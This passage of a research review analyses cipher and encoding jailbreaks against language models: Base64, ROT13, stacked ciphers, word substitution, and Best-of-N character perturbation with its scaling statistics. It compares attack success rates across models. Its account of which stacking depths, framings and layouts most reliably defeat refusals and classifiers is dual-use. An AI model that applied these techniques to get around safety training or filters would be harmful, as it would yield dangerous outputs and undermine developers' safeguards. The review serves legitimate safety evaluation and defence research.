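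Overall, requiring a Caesar-coded answer made little difference. When the prompt arrived as a single message, attacks succeeded 20.2% of the time with this requirement and 21.7% without it. But among the cases where the model had understood the question, the rates were 38.6% with it and 22.9% without. When the researchers spread the same prompt over several messages, the rates in the understood cases were 54.1% with the requirement and 26.7% without.

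Gibbs and colleagues take this as a warning that coded answers will become more dangerous as models improve. They may be right, but part of the rise could come from a change in the mix of models and requests. They counted every refusal as understood and every garbled answer as not understood. Judging by the single-message figures, models understood roughly 95% of the requests when answering in plain text and only about half when answering in Caesar cipher. The Caesar cipher group therefore leaves out many more cases and probably contains a larger share of answers from the stronger models. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B each understood about 94% of the single-message prompts, while GPT-3.5 understood 25%. A cleaner test would compare plain and coded answers to the same requests from one model that writes Caesar cipher reliably.

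### How well models decode common codes

In 2023, a model's ability to decode depended heavily on how common the code was. A Caesar cipher with a shift of 13 (ROT13) is no harder in principle than one with a shift of 2. ROT13 turns "water" into "jngre", and a shift of 2 turns it into "ycvgt". But ROT13 is much more common online, and *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that the choice of shift had a significant effect on GPT-4's decoding after adjusting for the text's length and predictability. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, reduced this problem but did not remove it. According to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), o1 still used more tokens on rare variants of a task than on common ones.

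Size alone did not help much with uncommon shifts. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded at most 36% of texts exactly at a shift of 12, while the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 both scored zero. Training for reasoning did not guarantee success either. *CipherBank* (2025) reports decryption scores of 45.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 40.6% for o1, and 25.9% and 0.8% for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview.

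Most models of that period could not decode harder ciphers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found exact-match rates near zero for most of its models on complex ciphers, even with worked examples in the prompt. Models can also struggle with ciphers that are simple for people. Bacon's cipher replaces each letter with five symbols of two kinds, such as AABAB. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* attributes models' trouble with it partly to length, since the encoded text uses almost eight times as many tokens.

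Stronger models can now encode and decode most Base64 strings correctly. *Base64Bench*, a benchmark from October 2025, tested models on encoding and decoding 1,700 strings without tools or written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7%, and GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting got 65.8%. Models with 8 billion parameters did very poorly. These scores understate how well the stronger models would read a request in English, because many of the strings were random characters, and common words and technical phrases were easy for all but the smallest models. When an answer only had to be 95% similar to the correct string, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 91.6%.

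The cheaper models have caught up too. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three of them as a check within *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, a study of hidden messages. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each recovered at least 86 of 87 messages in Base64 and 53 of 56 in hexadecimal, another standard computer encoding. A model's inability to read these two encodings is therefore no longer much protection against attacks that use them.

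### What became of the familiar encodings

Within months, there was a first sign that Base64 attacks had not become more successful, which suggests that their success depends on more than a model's ability to decode. Yong and colleagues ran Wei and colleagues' Base64 attack on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which refused 518 of 520 requests and gave one harmful answer. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against this attack. The high refusal rate makes that likely, since a model that had simply become worse at Base64 would have given unclear answers. It does not show whether GPT-4 was judging the decoded request or refusing anything in Base64.

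Success rates are also low in tests on small open models, but here the old explanation still applies, that the models cannot decode the text. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Without added defences, Base64 succeeded on at most 1.5% of requests and ROT13 on none. Removing all the vowels, which leaves text that is fairly easy to read, succeeded on up to 9%. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of its open models could decode ROT13 and that Llama 3.1 8B could not decode Base64 either.

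These two papers report different Base64 results for Qwen2.5 14B. *Fail-Closed Alignment* gives a success rate of 1.5%. In the other paper, about 21% of the model's answers to Base64 requests scored above 0.3 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. The second figure includes answers that were only partly useful to an attacker, and the papers used different requests. The gap is still large for what looks like the same attack, so a single low success rate is weak evidence that a model resists it.

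The same caution applies to *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), which studied malicious instructions planted in web pages that an AI agent reads. It describes Base64 as now "reliably detected", even by models with 8 billion parameters. When an attack fails on a model of that size, the model may have neither decoded the text nor detected the attack.

Tests on more capable models provide better evidence, although much of it concerns the filters around the models. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic collected 28 jailbreaks, including plain Base64, leetspeak and Morse code, and ran them with 25 harmful biology requests on three Claude models. They then checked whether Anthropic's deployed classifier, a guard model that screens the exchange, would have blocked the result. Most of the jailbreaks did not get past it, though some elaborate ciphers did. Because the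 test measured the classifier, it does not show how often the models would have refused without it.

*Base64Bench* unintentionally triggered these protections. Its tests were harmless, but it had to exclude Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 because they refused to take part or set off Anthropic's output filters too often. Some of the safety of recent models against Base64 may therefore come from treating the format itself as suspicious, which would make them less useful to people with ordinary reasons for using it.

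Other simple rewrites have also become much less effective. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, tested three that used fixed rules to make requests look like mathematics, for example by scattering symbols through the text. These succeeded 11.0% of the time on four models, compared with 8.0% for the same requests in plain text. The rate fell on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 10.7% in plain text to between 0% and 3.1%, but rose on GPT-4o mini, from 12.6% to as much as 30.2%. When a second language model recast each request as a real mathematical problem, the success rate across eight models averaged 46.3%. This rewriting changes the content as well as the spelling, and no fixed rule can reverse it.

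Hiding a single word can also be enough to get past a model's refusal. In *The TIP of the Iceberg*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) encoded only the key word of a request, in ten different ways. On six models from 2024, Caesar and Atbash (which reverses the alphabet) generally did worse than riddles and short computer programs whose solution was the missing word. On GPT-4o, the best variant for each of four requests succeeded between 67% and 94% of the time. Choosing the best of many variants inflates these figures, and four requests is a very small sample. But all the models had refused the plain versions every time, so protection against well-known ciphers evidently did not extend to every way of hiding a word.

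### What comparisons between released models can show

Two released models differ in more than capability. Developers change the size, training data and safety training together, and often add filters that outsiders cannot see. Any of these could cause a difference in attack success.

Some results above show how much safety training can matter when models have similar decoding ability. GPT-4 and Claude 2 could both converse in ASCII almost perfectly, but GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 68.3% of the crime requests and Claude 2 to none. GPT-4 also gave harmful answers to 34% of Base64 requests in spring 2023, but its June version did so for only 0.2%. The test sets differed, but it is very unlikely that GPT-4's general ability had changed enough to explain the drop.

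Size and release date are also poor guides to how well a model resists these attacks. The smallest model that Berezin and colleagues tested, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, was one of the two most resistant, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was much easier to attack. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita tested two recent models with requests recast as problems in set theory, which succeeded 27.7% of the time on GPT-5 and 67.3% on Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had an extra filter that blocked some biology and weapons requests before they reached the model, so this test partly compares filters.

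These comparisons show that a model has to be able to read a code before the code can be used against it. In Base64, 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were unclear, and in Caesar cipher it failed completely. The comparisons are much weaker evidence that models get worse at refusing as they become more capable, and in CipherChat the rough correction for valid answers suggests the opposite. To settle the question, researchers would need models of several sizes that all had the same safety training and could all read the code. The Llama 2 models came closer than most to sharing the same safety training, but they could not all read the code. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by teaching a code to a single model, though the teaching itself may weaken its refusals.

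## Tests that add layers of encoding one at a time

Sending one model the same requests under more and more layers of encoding keeps its safety training constant, which avoids the main problem with comparing released models. The main studies of this kind used models from 2024 and 2025. On some of those models, a second layer made attacks much more successful as long as the model could still decode the text. Deeper stacks of random ciphers were too hard to decode reliably, and attacks succeeded less often again. GPT-5, the newest model in these tests, decoded most two-layer requests but gave almost no harmful answers.

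### Two ciphers instead of one

Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, compared single ciphers with pairs of them. They took 50 requests from AdvBench, covering 14 categories of harm, and sent them to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They set Gemini's safety filter to its strictest level. They also added a "priming sentence" to each request, which contained no unsafe words but pressed the model for a full answer.

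Before testing any attacks, the researchers measured how well GPT-4o and Gemini decoded harmless sentences in ten ciphers. The two models decoded 45% of sentences in common ciphers, 25% in uncommon ones and 16% in ciphers the researchers had devised. The average fell by about 23% when random characters replaced the words, so the models were relying partly on context. A second cipher makes this harder because the model has to undo one layer before ordinary words appear.

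When requests were encoded with only one cipher, GPT-4o easily read the best-known ciphers, but they made poor attacks. It decoded all the Base64 requests and gave harmful answers to 10% of them. It decoded 98% of the ROT13 requests and gave harmful answers to 24%. The most successful single ciphers were word reversal and word substitution, which each got harmful answers to 40% of requests. Word substitution, which Gibbs and colleagues also used, comes with a key to the replaced words.

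Handa and colleagues built all their two-layer attacks on word substitution. If the key replaces "water" with "paint" and "plants" with "clouds", "water the plants" becomes "paint the clouds", and reversing each word then gives "tniap eht sduolc". The table shows how the four models responded to substitution alone and to substitution followed by word reversal. The first column of figures gives the success rate for the priming sentence without any cipher.

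| Model | Priming only: success | One layer: decoded | One layer: success | Two layers: decoded | Two layers: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% | 40% | 92% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 92% | 66% | 2% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 82% | 54% | 8% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 90% | 88% | 0% | 46% |

Adding the second layer nearly doubled the number of requests on which the attack succeeded against GPT-4o, from 20 to 39. It reduced the attack's success on the other three models, which could no longer decode the text. The increase on GPT-4o is too large to explain by chance, as the 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are roughly 28% to 54% with one layer and 65% to 87% with two.

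The attack also tended to succeed more often when GPT-4o could decode the second cipher more reliably. Handa and colleagues tried four second ciphers and applied each to the sentence, the key or both, which makes twelve versions of the attack. GPT-4o decoded six versions at least half the time, and their attack success rates ranged from 60% to 78%. It decoded the other six at most 26% of the time, and their attack success rates ranged from 8% to 42%. On the three weaker models, all twelve versions succeeded less often than substitution alone.

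### Success without decoding

On the weaker models, the attack success rate was often higher than the decoding rate, which could not happen if attacks worked only when the model decoded the whole request. Llama 3.1 8B decoded none of the 50 requests in the table's two-layer attack, but the judge marked 46% of its answers as unsafe. Handa and colleagues attribute this to partial decoding, since they saw models restore some of the words and infer the rest. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

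With the request in plain text, the priming sentence succeeded on 66% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B and 48% with the 70-billion-parameter version. Adding two layers of encoding did not improve the attack on either Llama model, and made it clearly worse on the smaller one. GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the primed plain-text requests, so its results depend on the ciphers.

The attack in the table also left part of the prompt readable, because it reversed the words only in the sentence and left the original words visible in the key. When Handa and colleagues reversed the words in both the sentence and the key, success on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 46% to 8%. With ROT13 as the second cipher, it fell from 44% to 4%, and Gemini's rate fell from 32% to zero. Encoding the key but not the sentence made little difference on the 8-billion-parameter model, so being able to read either part seems to have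 been enough for it to produce something unsafe.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, received only the model's answer, not the request, so it could count an unsafe answer to a misread question as a successful attack. Three people checked 50 of its verdicts. Their agreement with the judge averaged 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while their agreement with one another averaged 0.81.

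These problems make the weaker models' success rates hard to interpret. GPT-4o's results are more convincing, because it decoded nearly all the requests and priming alone had no effect on it, but those results did not replicate on a second test set.

### The same attack on other requests

Handa and colleagues repeated their tests with requests from JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful prompts. The attack success rate on GPT-4o was already 77% with word substitution alone, and adding word reversal lowered it to 74%. The rates for the weaker models also fell less than before, from 51% to 48% for Gemini, 62% to 61% for Llama 3.1 70B and 79% to 62% for Llama 3.1 8B. Their decoding rates still fell sharply, to between 4% and 26%, while GPT-4o decoded 90% of the prompts.

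GPT-4o refused so few of the substituted requests that the second layer may have had little room to raise the success rate. Word reversal alone succeeded on 56% of the JailbreakBench requests, and adding substitution to it raised the rate by 18 points. Whether a second layer seems to help can therefore depend on which single cipher the researchers use as the baseline.

The results on capability also differ between the two test sets. Handa and colleagues observed that when two models decode a cipher about equally well, the larger one tends to be safer. With word substitution on AdvBench, GPT-4o decoded 98% of requests and gave harmful answers to 40%, while Gemini decoded 92% and gave harmful answers to 66%. On JailbreakBench the order reversed, with 77% for GPT-4o and 51% for Gemini, although GPT-4o again decoded slightly more. GPT-4o's Base64 results also differed, at 10% on AdvBench and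 51% on JailbreakBench. AdvBench is old and widely used, so developers may be more familiar with its requests, but Handa and colleagues did not test whether this explains the difference.

### Stacks of up to six ciphers

Two layers are too few to show where attack success peaks. Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested up to six in *Three Minds, One Legend*. Their main tests used eight ciphers, including Caesar, hexadecimal, several kinds of reversal and a letter grid of their own design. In the version most useful for studying depth, they drew ciphers at random without repeats. The prompt listed the steps for undoing the stack, so extra layers gave the model a longer procedure to carry out without mistakes but did not require it to identify the ciphers.

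The tests used 125 harmful requests on reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Single ciphers mostly failed, except on DeepSeek-R1 and on Gemini 2.0 Flash at one of its two safety settings. Adding a second layer raised the success rate by about 50 to 60 percentage points, and a third raised it moderately. From the fourth layer on, random stacks became less successful. The table shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's decoding and success rates for the first three layers. Its last column divides the success rate by the decoding rate to estimate how often the model answered a request that it had decoded.

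| Depth | Decoded | Success | Success as a share of decoded requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 1.6% | 2% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 53.6% | 54% |
| 3 | 91.6% | 65.6% | 72% |

Adding a second layer of encoding raised the number of successful requests from 2 to 67 out of 125. Claude decoded almost every request at both depths, so it must have become much less likely to refuse the requests it decoded. The third layer added only 15 more successes because Claude refused even less often, but decoding errors began to offset the gain. By the sixth layer, Claude could decode only about half the requests.

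This rise and fall matches what the two-factor model predicts when refusals weaken quickly and then level off. The results also count against the idea that restoring the plain text brings refusals back, because Claude restored 99% of the two-layer requests and still gave harmful answers to more than half of them.

The results are less useful for separating mismatched generalization from overload, because a second layer makes text both less familiar and harder to decode. A test of single ciphers provides limited evidence. Nguyen and colleagues sent OpenAI's o4-mini 1,583 requests in each of nine ciphers. Their own grid cipher, which safety training is unlikely to have covered, succeeded on 27.5% of requests, compared with 27.2% for the familiar Caesar cipher. The unfamiliar cipher therefore had no clear advantage when the model received instructions for reading it.

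One of the nine, the Vigenère cipher, shifts each letter by an amount that depends on a keyword. o4-mini decoded only 45% of requests in this cipher, compared with at least 97.9% in every other cipher. The Vigenère cipher also had the lowest attack success rate, 15.2%, but that is about a third of the requests o4-mini decoded, a larger share than for any other cipher. This would fit the overload hypothesis if none of the successes came from requests the model only partly decoded. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the Vigenère cipher from their later tests, so its effect in a stack is unknown.

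### The same model with reasoning on and off

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. Nguyen and colleagues ran both modes on stacks of one to six ciphers, which tests the effect of reasoning within a single model.

The attack's success rate peaked at two layers without reasoning and at three layers with it. The peak with reasoning was higher, at above 65%, and the attack worked better with reasoning on at every depth from two to six layers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that reasoning may help a model resist simple attacks, such as a single cipher, but make it more vulnerable to more complex ones.

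Reasoning could explain the higher, later peak in two ways. It lets a model work through each decoding step, which would help it read deeper stacks. It could also weaken refusals directly, as *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* found with long stretches of harmless reasoning. The second effect would be the more serious failure of safety training.

This is compatible with Rivasseau's finding that reasoning models wrote out the decoded request and refused it, because Rivasseau tested single codes, for which Nguyen and colleagues also suspect that reasoning helps. The two studies also used different models, and Nguyen and colleagues added a fictional story to the encoding.

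### How much of the effect comes from depth

The story presented the encoded request as material for a novel. Fiction is a common jailbreak, so the framing accounts for some of the success. It cannot explain the whole rise, because only 1.6% of attacks on Claude succeeded with the same framing and one layer. The framing may still have made the second layer more effective than it would have been alone. Testing that would require encoded requests without the story at each number of layers.

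Nguyen and colleagues tested a layout on Claude that was meant to make decoding less demanding. They kept the story but moved the encoded text to a separate part of the prompt. Success with one layer rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, even though the decoding rate barely changed. It also rose from 53.6% to 64.2% with two layers and from 65.6% to 69.2% with three. Adding a second layer still had a large effect, but the size of that effect depended on the layout. If overload were the main reason for Claude's failure to refuse, the easier layout should have lowered the success rate.

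The choice of requests made the effect of the second layer look larger. Nguyen and colleagues began with 1,583 requests from four collections and tried the nine single ciphers on o4-mini. No cipher succeeded on more than 27.5% of requests, but for 81.3% of requests, at least one cipher worked. The researchers chose their 125 from the remaining 296, which o4-mini had refused or failed to decode with every cipher.

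That selection guarantees a low attack success rate on o4-mini at depth one. It probably lowers the rate on other models too, since developers often take the same requests seriously. On an unselected sample, single ciphers would succeed more often, leaving less room for a second layer to improve the rate. The selection is reasonable for testing whether stacked ciphers work on requests that models firmly refuse, but the results do not show how much a second layer adds for ordinary requests.

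As expected, single encodings did badly on the selected requests with o4-mini, where Leetspeak, ROT13 and Base64 each succeeded on at most 3.2%, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where none succeeded. With DeepSeek-R1, the same three encodings succeeded on 44% to 53% of requests, and random stacks succeeded on 96.8%. The requests were therefore not especially hard to break on DeepSeek-R1, and its weak refusals left less room for stacking to improve on single encodings.

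Nguyen and colleagues also ran the two-layer attack that Handa and colleagues had designed. It succeeded on 16.8% of requests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while random two-layer stacks succeeded on 53.6% of the same requests. The attacks differ in their ciphers, their framing and the help they give with decoding, so the number of layers alone is a poor guide to how dangerous a stack is.

The paper's headline success rates are even higher, between 79.2% and 100%, but they do not measure the effect of a particular depth. They come from a version of the attack that adapted to each model's responses and kept trying at depths of up to six. An attack counted as successful if any attempt worked (a best-of-n count), so the success rate could only stay the same or rise as the depth limit increased. The random stacks are better evidence about depth because their success rate could also fall as layers were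 added, and it did fall.

The grading was more careful than in Handa and colleagues' study. An automated judge scored how harmful each answer was and how well it matched the request, and then people reviewed every answer it flagged. Their review lowered the adaptive attack's rates by 3 to 6 points, except where the rate was 100%. Because they reviewed only flagged answers, they could not find harmful ones the judge missed.

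The published version of *Three Minds, One Legend* (Anh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an 85.6% success rate for stacked ciphers on o4-mini, up from 80.8% in the first version. Their lead over the best competing attack shrank from 27.2 percentage points to 17.2, so the best competing success rate must have risen by more than theirs did.

### Adding other kinds of disguise

An attacker can also complicate a request without adding another cipher. In *StructuralSleight*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2024) placed AdvBench's 520 requests inside unusual text structures, such as trees, tables and pieces of code. They then added either an encoding or a list of unrelated tasks that the model had to complete first. A third version combined the structures, the encoding and the tasks.

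This experiment tests whether adding more disguise keeps helping the attacker, though it is not stacking in the strict sense because the structures and task lists do not need decoding. Li, Xing and colleagues expected the full version to do best, but it did worse than the best partial version on all five models. The drop was small on GPT-4 (60% to 54%) and GPT-4o (95% to 91%), and large on Claude 2.0 (96% to 18%), Claude 3 Opus (82% to 20%) and Llama 3 70B (92% to 46%).

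That comparison favors the partial versions because each model's partial figure is the best of 24 combinations, while its full figure comes from only one. A fairer comparison uses the partial versions with the same encoding and kind of structure as the full version.

| Model | Structure and encoding | Structure and tasks | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.9% | 17.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
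| Claude 2.0 | 95.6% | 0.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.2% | 3.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.3% | 24.4% | 46.0% |

Adding the task list to an encoded request still sharply reduced success on both Claude models and on Llama 3, but it made little difference on GPT-4o. On GPT-4, the full version succeeded much more often than either partial version. The comparisons in the GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 rows are less exact because the structure used appears to have differed between the partial and full versions.

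Li, Xing and colleagues attribute the declines to prompts that were too complicated for the models to follow. They did not measure decoding separately, so refusals could also be responsible. The two Claude models rejected most of the requests that came with a task list and no encoding. The list itself may have made refusals more likely, offsetting some of the encoding's effect. If so, a more elaborate prompt can fail even when the model is able to read it.

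Different forms of disguise can also reinforce one another. On GPT-4o, character-level encoding alone succeeded on 7.5% of requests and the best structure alone on 37.7%, but the best combination succeeded on 94.6%. Li, Xing and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, and its verdicts matched human labels on 87.5% of 520 answers chosen to be hard to grade. Errors at that rate would not explain such a large difference.

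Structure alone worked best against the weakest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, where its success rate reached 90.4%, compared with at most 37.7% on any other model. The researchers did not test the encoded versions on GPT-3.5 Turbo because it had trouble with complex encodings. As with the AIM role-play, the weaker model was easier to attack when the attack required no decoding.

### When depth helps and when it hurts

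A second layer helps an attacker most when the model refuses the single-layer version but can still decode the two-layer one. That was the case for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the selected requests and for GPT-4o on AdvBench. It helps less when a single layer already works, as with DeepSeek-R1 and with GPT-4o on JailbreakBench. Once decoding starts to fail, another layer usually makes the attack less successful. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached that point at two layers, while random stacks became less successful on the reasoning models starting at the fourth layer.

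That limit has probably risen since. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a benchmark on which five frontier models broke 65% to 86% of the cryptographic schemes with known practical weaknesses. Breaking such schemes is a different task from following instructions to undo a stack of encodings, and the benchmark did not test refusals. Still, models that can do this probably lose track of four simple ciphers less often than 2025 models did.

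Better decoding would make deeper stacks more dangerous if refusals stayed as weak as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but GPT-5's results suggest that refusals can improve too. In a later version of their study, from October 2025, Handa and colleagues ran the two-layer attacks on GPT-5, which decoded 72% to 82% of the requests. The attacks' success rates ranged from 0% to 8%, so even the most successful attack got harmful answers to only about one in ten of the requests GPT-5 decoded.

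GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ most clearly when the second cipher replaces each letter in the sentence with its neighbor on the keyboard. GPT-4o decoded 14% of these requests and gave harmful answers to 42%, while GPT-5 decoded 78% and gave harmful answers to 4%. This contradicts Handa and colleagues' broader conclusion that models become more vulnerable to complex attacks as their reasoning improves.

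GPT-5 did not simply refuse every encoded request. Handa and colleagues rewrote the 50 AdvBench requests to be harmless while keeping their alarming words, then encoded them with one cipher at a time. GPT-5 gave the most reliable answers of the four models tested. The researchers did not report this check for two-layer requests, so GPT-5 may still treat deeper encoding as suspicious in itself.

The other new model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, also reasons before answering, but its results look much worse. The highest attack success rate was 60% with one cipher and 72% with two. But the judge often marked the model's reasoning as unsafe, so these figures do not measure how often its final answers were harmful. The effect of the second layer also varied widely, and attacks that applied word reversal to the sentence succeeded only 38% of the time.

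GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in both safety training and reasoning, and its resistance could come from either. Reasoning alone does not seem to be enough, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was easier to attack with reasoning on once the stack had two or more layers. Handa and colleagues' attacks used at most two layers and were less effective on Claude than random stacks of the same depth. GPT-5's low rates therefore show that a strong decoder can withstand these attacks, but not how GPT-5 would respond to the stacks that worked best on Claude.

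## How much of the gain comes from repeated attempts

An attacker with many transformations can stack several in one prompt or resend the same request with a different encoding each time. In a study that does both, some of the successes that appear to come from stacking may come from the extra attempts. The largest test of randomly stacked transformations has this problem, because trying every transformation on its own worked about as well as stacking them.

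### Random compositions against single transformations

Huang tested the 20 transformations described earlier on five models from 2024, using HarmBench's 320 test requests. For each request, a program chose random compositions of transformations, and the request counted as broken if any composition produced a harmful answer. The attack rarely worked with one composition per request, but with 25, the share of requests broken ranged from 83.8% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 91.2% on Claude 3 Opus. It was 88.1% on both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so the study gives little evidence that more capable models were easier or harder to break.

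Huang also tried each of the 20 transformations alone, once per request, and again counted a request as broken if any attempt worked. Many of the transformations did badly alone, but together they broke about as many requests as the 25 compositions did. Huang concluded that a random composition is, on average, about as effective as a single transformation. On this evidence, trying many different transformations helped the attacker a great deal, while stacking them had no clear effect.

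The comparison can't show that depth had no effect, because the two tests differed in both the number of attempts and the prompts. The compositions had 25 attempts and the single transformations had 20. In the single-transformation test, the request and the answer were both in the same code. In the composition test, only one of them was in the stacked code, and the other was in a single code or plain text. A prompt layout that favored single codes could have hidden a benefit from depth, and one that favored compositions could have hidden a disadvantage.

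The 20 transformations together broke far more requests than the best of them did alone. Huang also took this to suggest that they exploit different weaknesses, in which case developers might need a separate defence for each. The gap alone doesn't show this, because twenty attempts that all exploit the same weakness, each with a small chance of success, would also break far more requests together than any one of them would. The single-cipher results in *Three Minds, One Legend* have the same pattern.

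### The best-of-n formula

If each attempt succeeds with chance p, independently of the others, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

best-of-n success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.07 and n = 25, this gives about 84%, which is Huang's result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attack that fails 93 times in 100 can therefore have a reported success rate above 80%. With 20 attempts at the same p, the rate would be only 77%.

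The formula treats all requests as equally hard, but a model may refuse one request nearly every time and answer another after a few tries. A failed attempt is a sign that the request is one of the hard ones, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the average success rate implies. Attempts pooled across requests are therefore not independent, even if the attempts on each request are.

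The invented cases below all have an average single-attempt success rate of 7%.

| Chance of success per attempt | Best-of-25 success |
|---|---|
| 7% on every request | 84% |
| 12% on half the requests, 2% on the other half | 68% |
| 14% on half the requests, 0% on the other half | 49% |

When requests differ in difficulty, putting an average single-attempt rate into the formula always overstates best-of-n success. Extra attempts add little on easy requests, which would have succeeded anyway, or on the hardest ones. Working backwards from the best-of-n rate therefore understates the average single-attempt rate, so Huang's compositions must have succeeded at least 7% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at least 9% on Claude 3 Opus, and probably more often.

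Differences between transformations have the opposite effect. Suppose that for one request, one of 20 transformations works 90% of the time and the other 19 work 2.6% of the time. The average is still 7%, but trying each once succeeds 94% of the time, compared with 77% if all 20 worked 7% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which encoding a model handles badly therefore gains from trying a varied set. This could be part of why Huang's 20 single transformations did about as well as 25 compositions.

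Differences between best-of-n figures also shrink as the figures approach 100%. Doubling an attack's single-attempt success rate, p, from 0.07 to 0.14 raises best-of-25 success only from 84% to 98%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Llama 3.1 8B with no added defences. One encoding succeeded on about 50% of single attempts and random character changes on about 11%, but after 100 attempts they had broken 95% and 89% of requests respectively. Huang's results are high enough that the same effect could have hidden a moderate difference between single and stacked codes.

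### Random character changes

If attempts matter this much, an attack might not need ciphers at all. Hughes, Price and colleagues tested this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), using changes that leave a request readable. Their program scrambled letters, capitalized letters at random and swapped some characters for others, so that "water the plants" might become "wAtre tHe plnaTs". It sent a new random version each time, stopping when the model gave a harmful answer or after 10,000 attempts. The tests used 159 HarmBench requests, and the researchers read every answer the automated judge flagged.

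A single attempt with the unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With altered versions of the request, the success rate rose to 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% after 100 attempts and 89% after 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most resistant of the eight text systems, but the attack still succeeded on half of the requests.

Some of the gain comes from repeated attempts, because these models choose their words partly at random and may refuse a prompt one time and answer it the next. To measure that share, Hughes and colleagues sent the unaltered requests 500 times. On the strongest model from each of three developers, the altered versions got answers to 3.5 to 22 times as many requests in the same number of attempts. The researchers also reran the attack at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. The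 success rate fell by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 (Gemini 1.5 Pro), so the character changes provided much of the variation by themselves.

The changes that worked had no visible pattern. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it drew another harmful answer only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. They concluded that the attack works by adding randomness to the input, and that no particular alteration is especially effective. Almost any rewording may change a model's response to a request near the edge of what it refuses, so part of the gain from Huang's 20 ciphers may come from trying 20 rewordings. A best-of-n total can't show whether the ciphers also raise the chance of success on each attempt.

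Hughes and colleagues combined the character changes with another kind of jailbreak, a long passage designed to weaken refusals. They put the same passage in front of each request and varied its characters along with those of the request. Final success rates rose by 12 percentage points on GPT-4o, 20 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the passage alone succeeded only 6.3% of the time, but adding it to the character changes cut the number of attempts needed to reach 74% from about 6,000 to 274. Two weak methods can therefore be much stronger together, but neither method here was a cipher, and Hughes and colleagues left ciphers to future work.

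### How success grows with the number of attempts

Hughes and colleagues found that success followed a fairly regular curve. If ASR(N) is the share of requests broken within N attempts, then

−log ASR(N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law, and it is useful for forecasting. From the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers predicted text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

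The curve is puzzling because the best-of-n formula predicts much faster improvement. For a single request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks by the same factor with each new attempt, which is exponential decay. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reexamined the data and found that individual requests followed this pattern. The average improved slowly because a small number of requests had very low chances of success and kept failing long after the others had succeeded. Llama 3 8B had no such group of requests, and its average success rate rose faster than a power law.

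Hughes and colleagues also found that the same requests tended to be hard for different models, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. A test set with more of these hard requests would make the same attack look slower, even on the same model.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, accounted for the spread of difficulty by assuming that the chances of success across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They estimated its shape from 100 attempts per request, and their predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 points on average. Predictions made by applying the best-of-n formula to each request's observed success rate were off by 12.04 points, partly because this method treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable.

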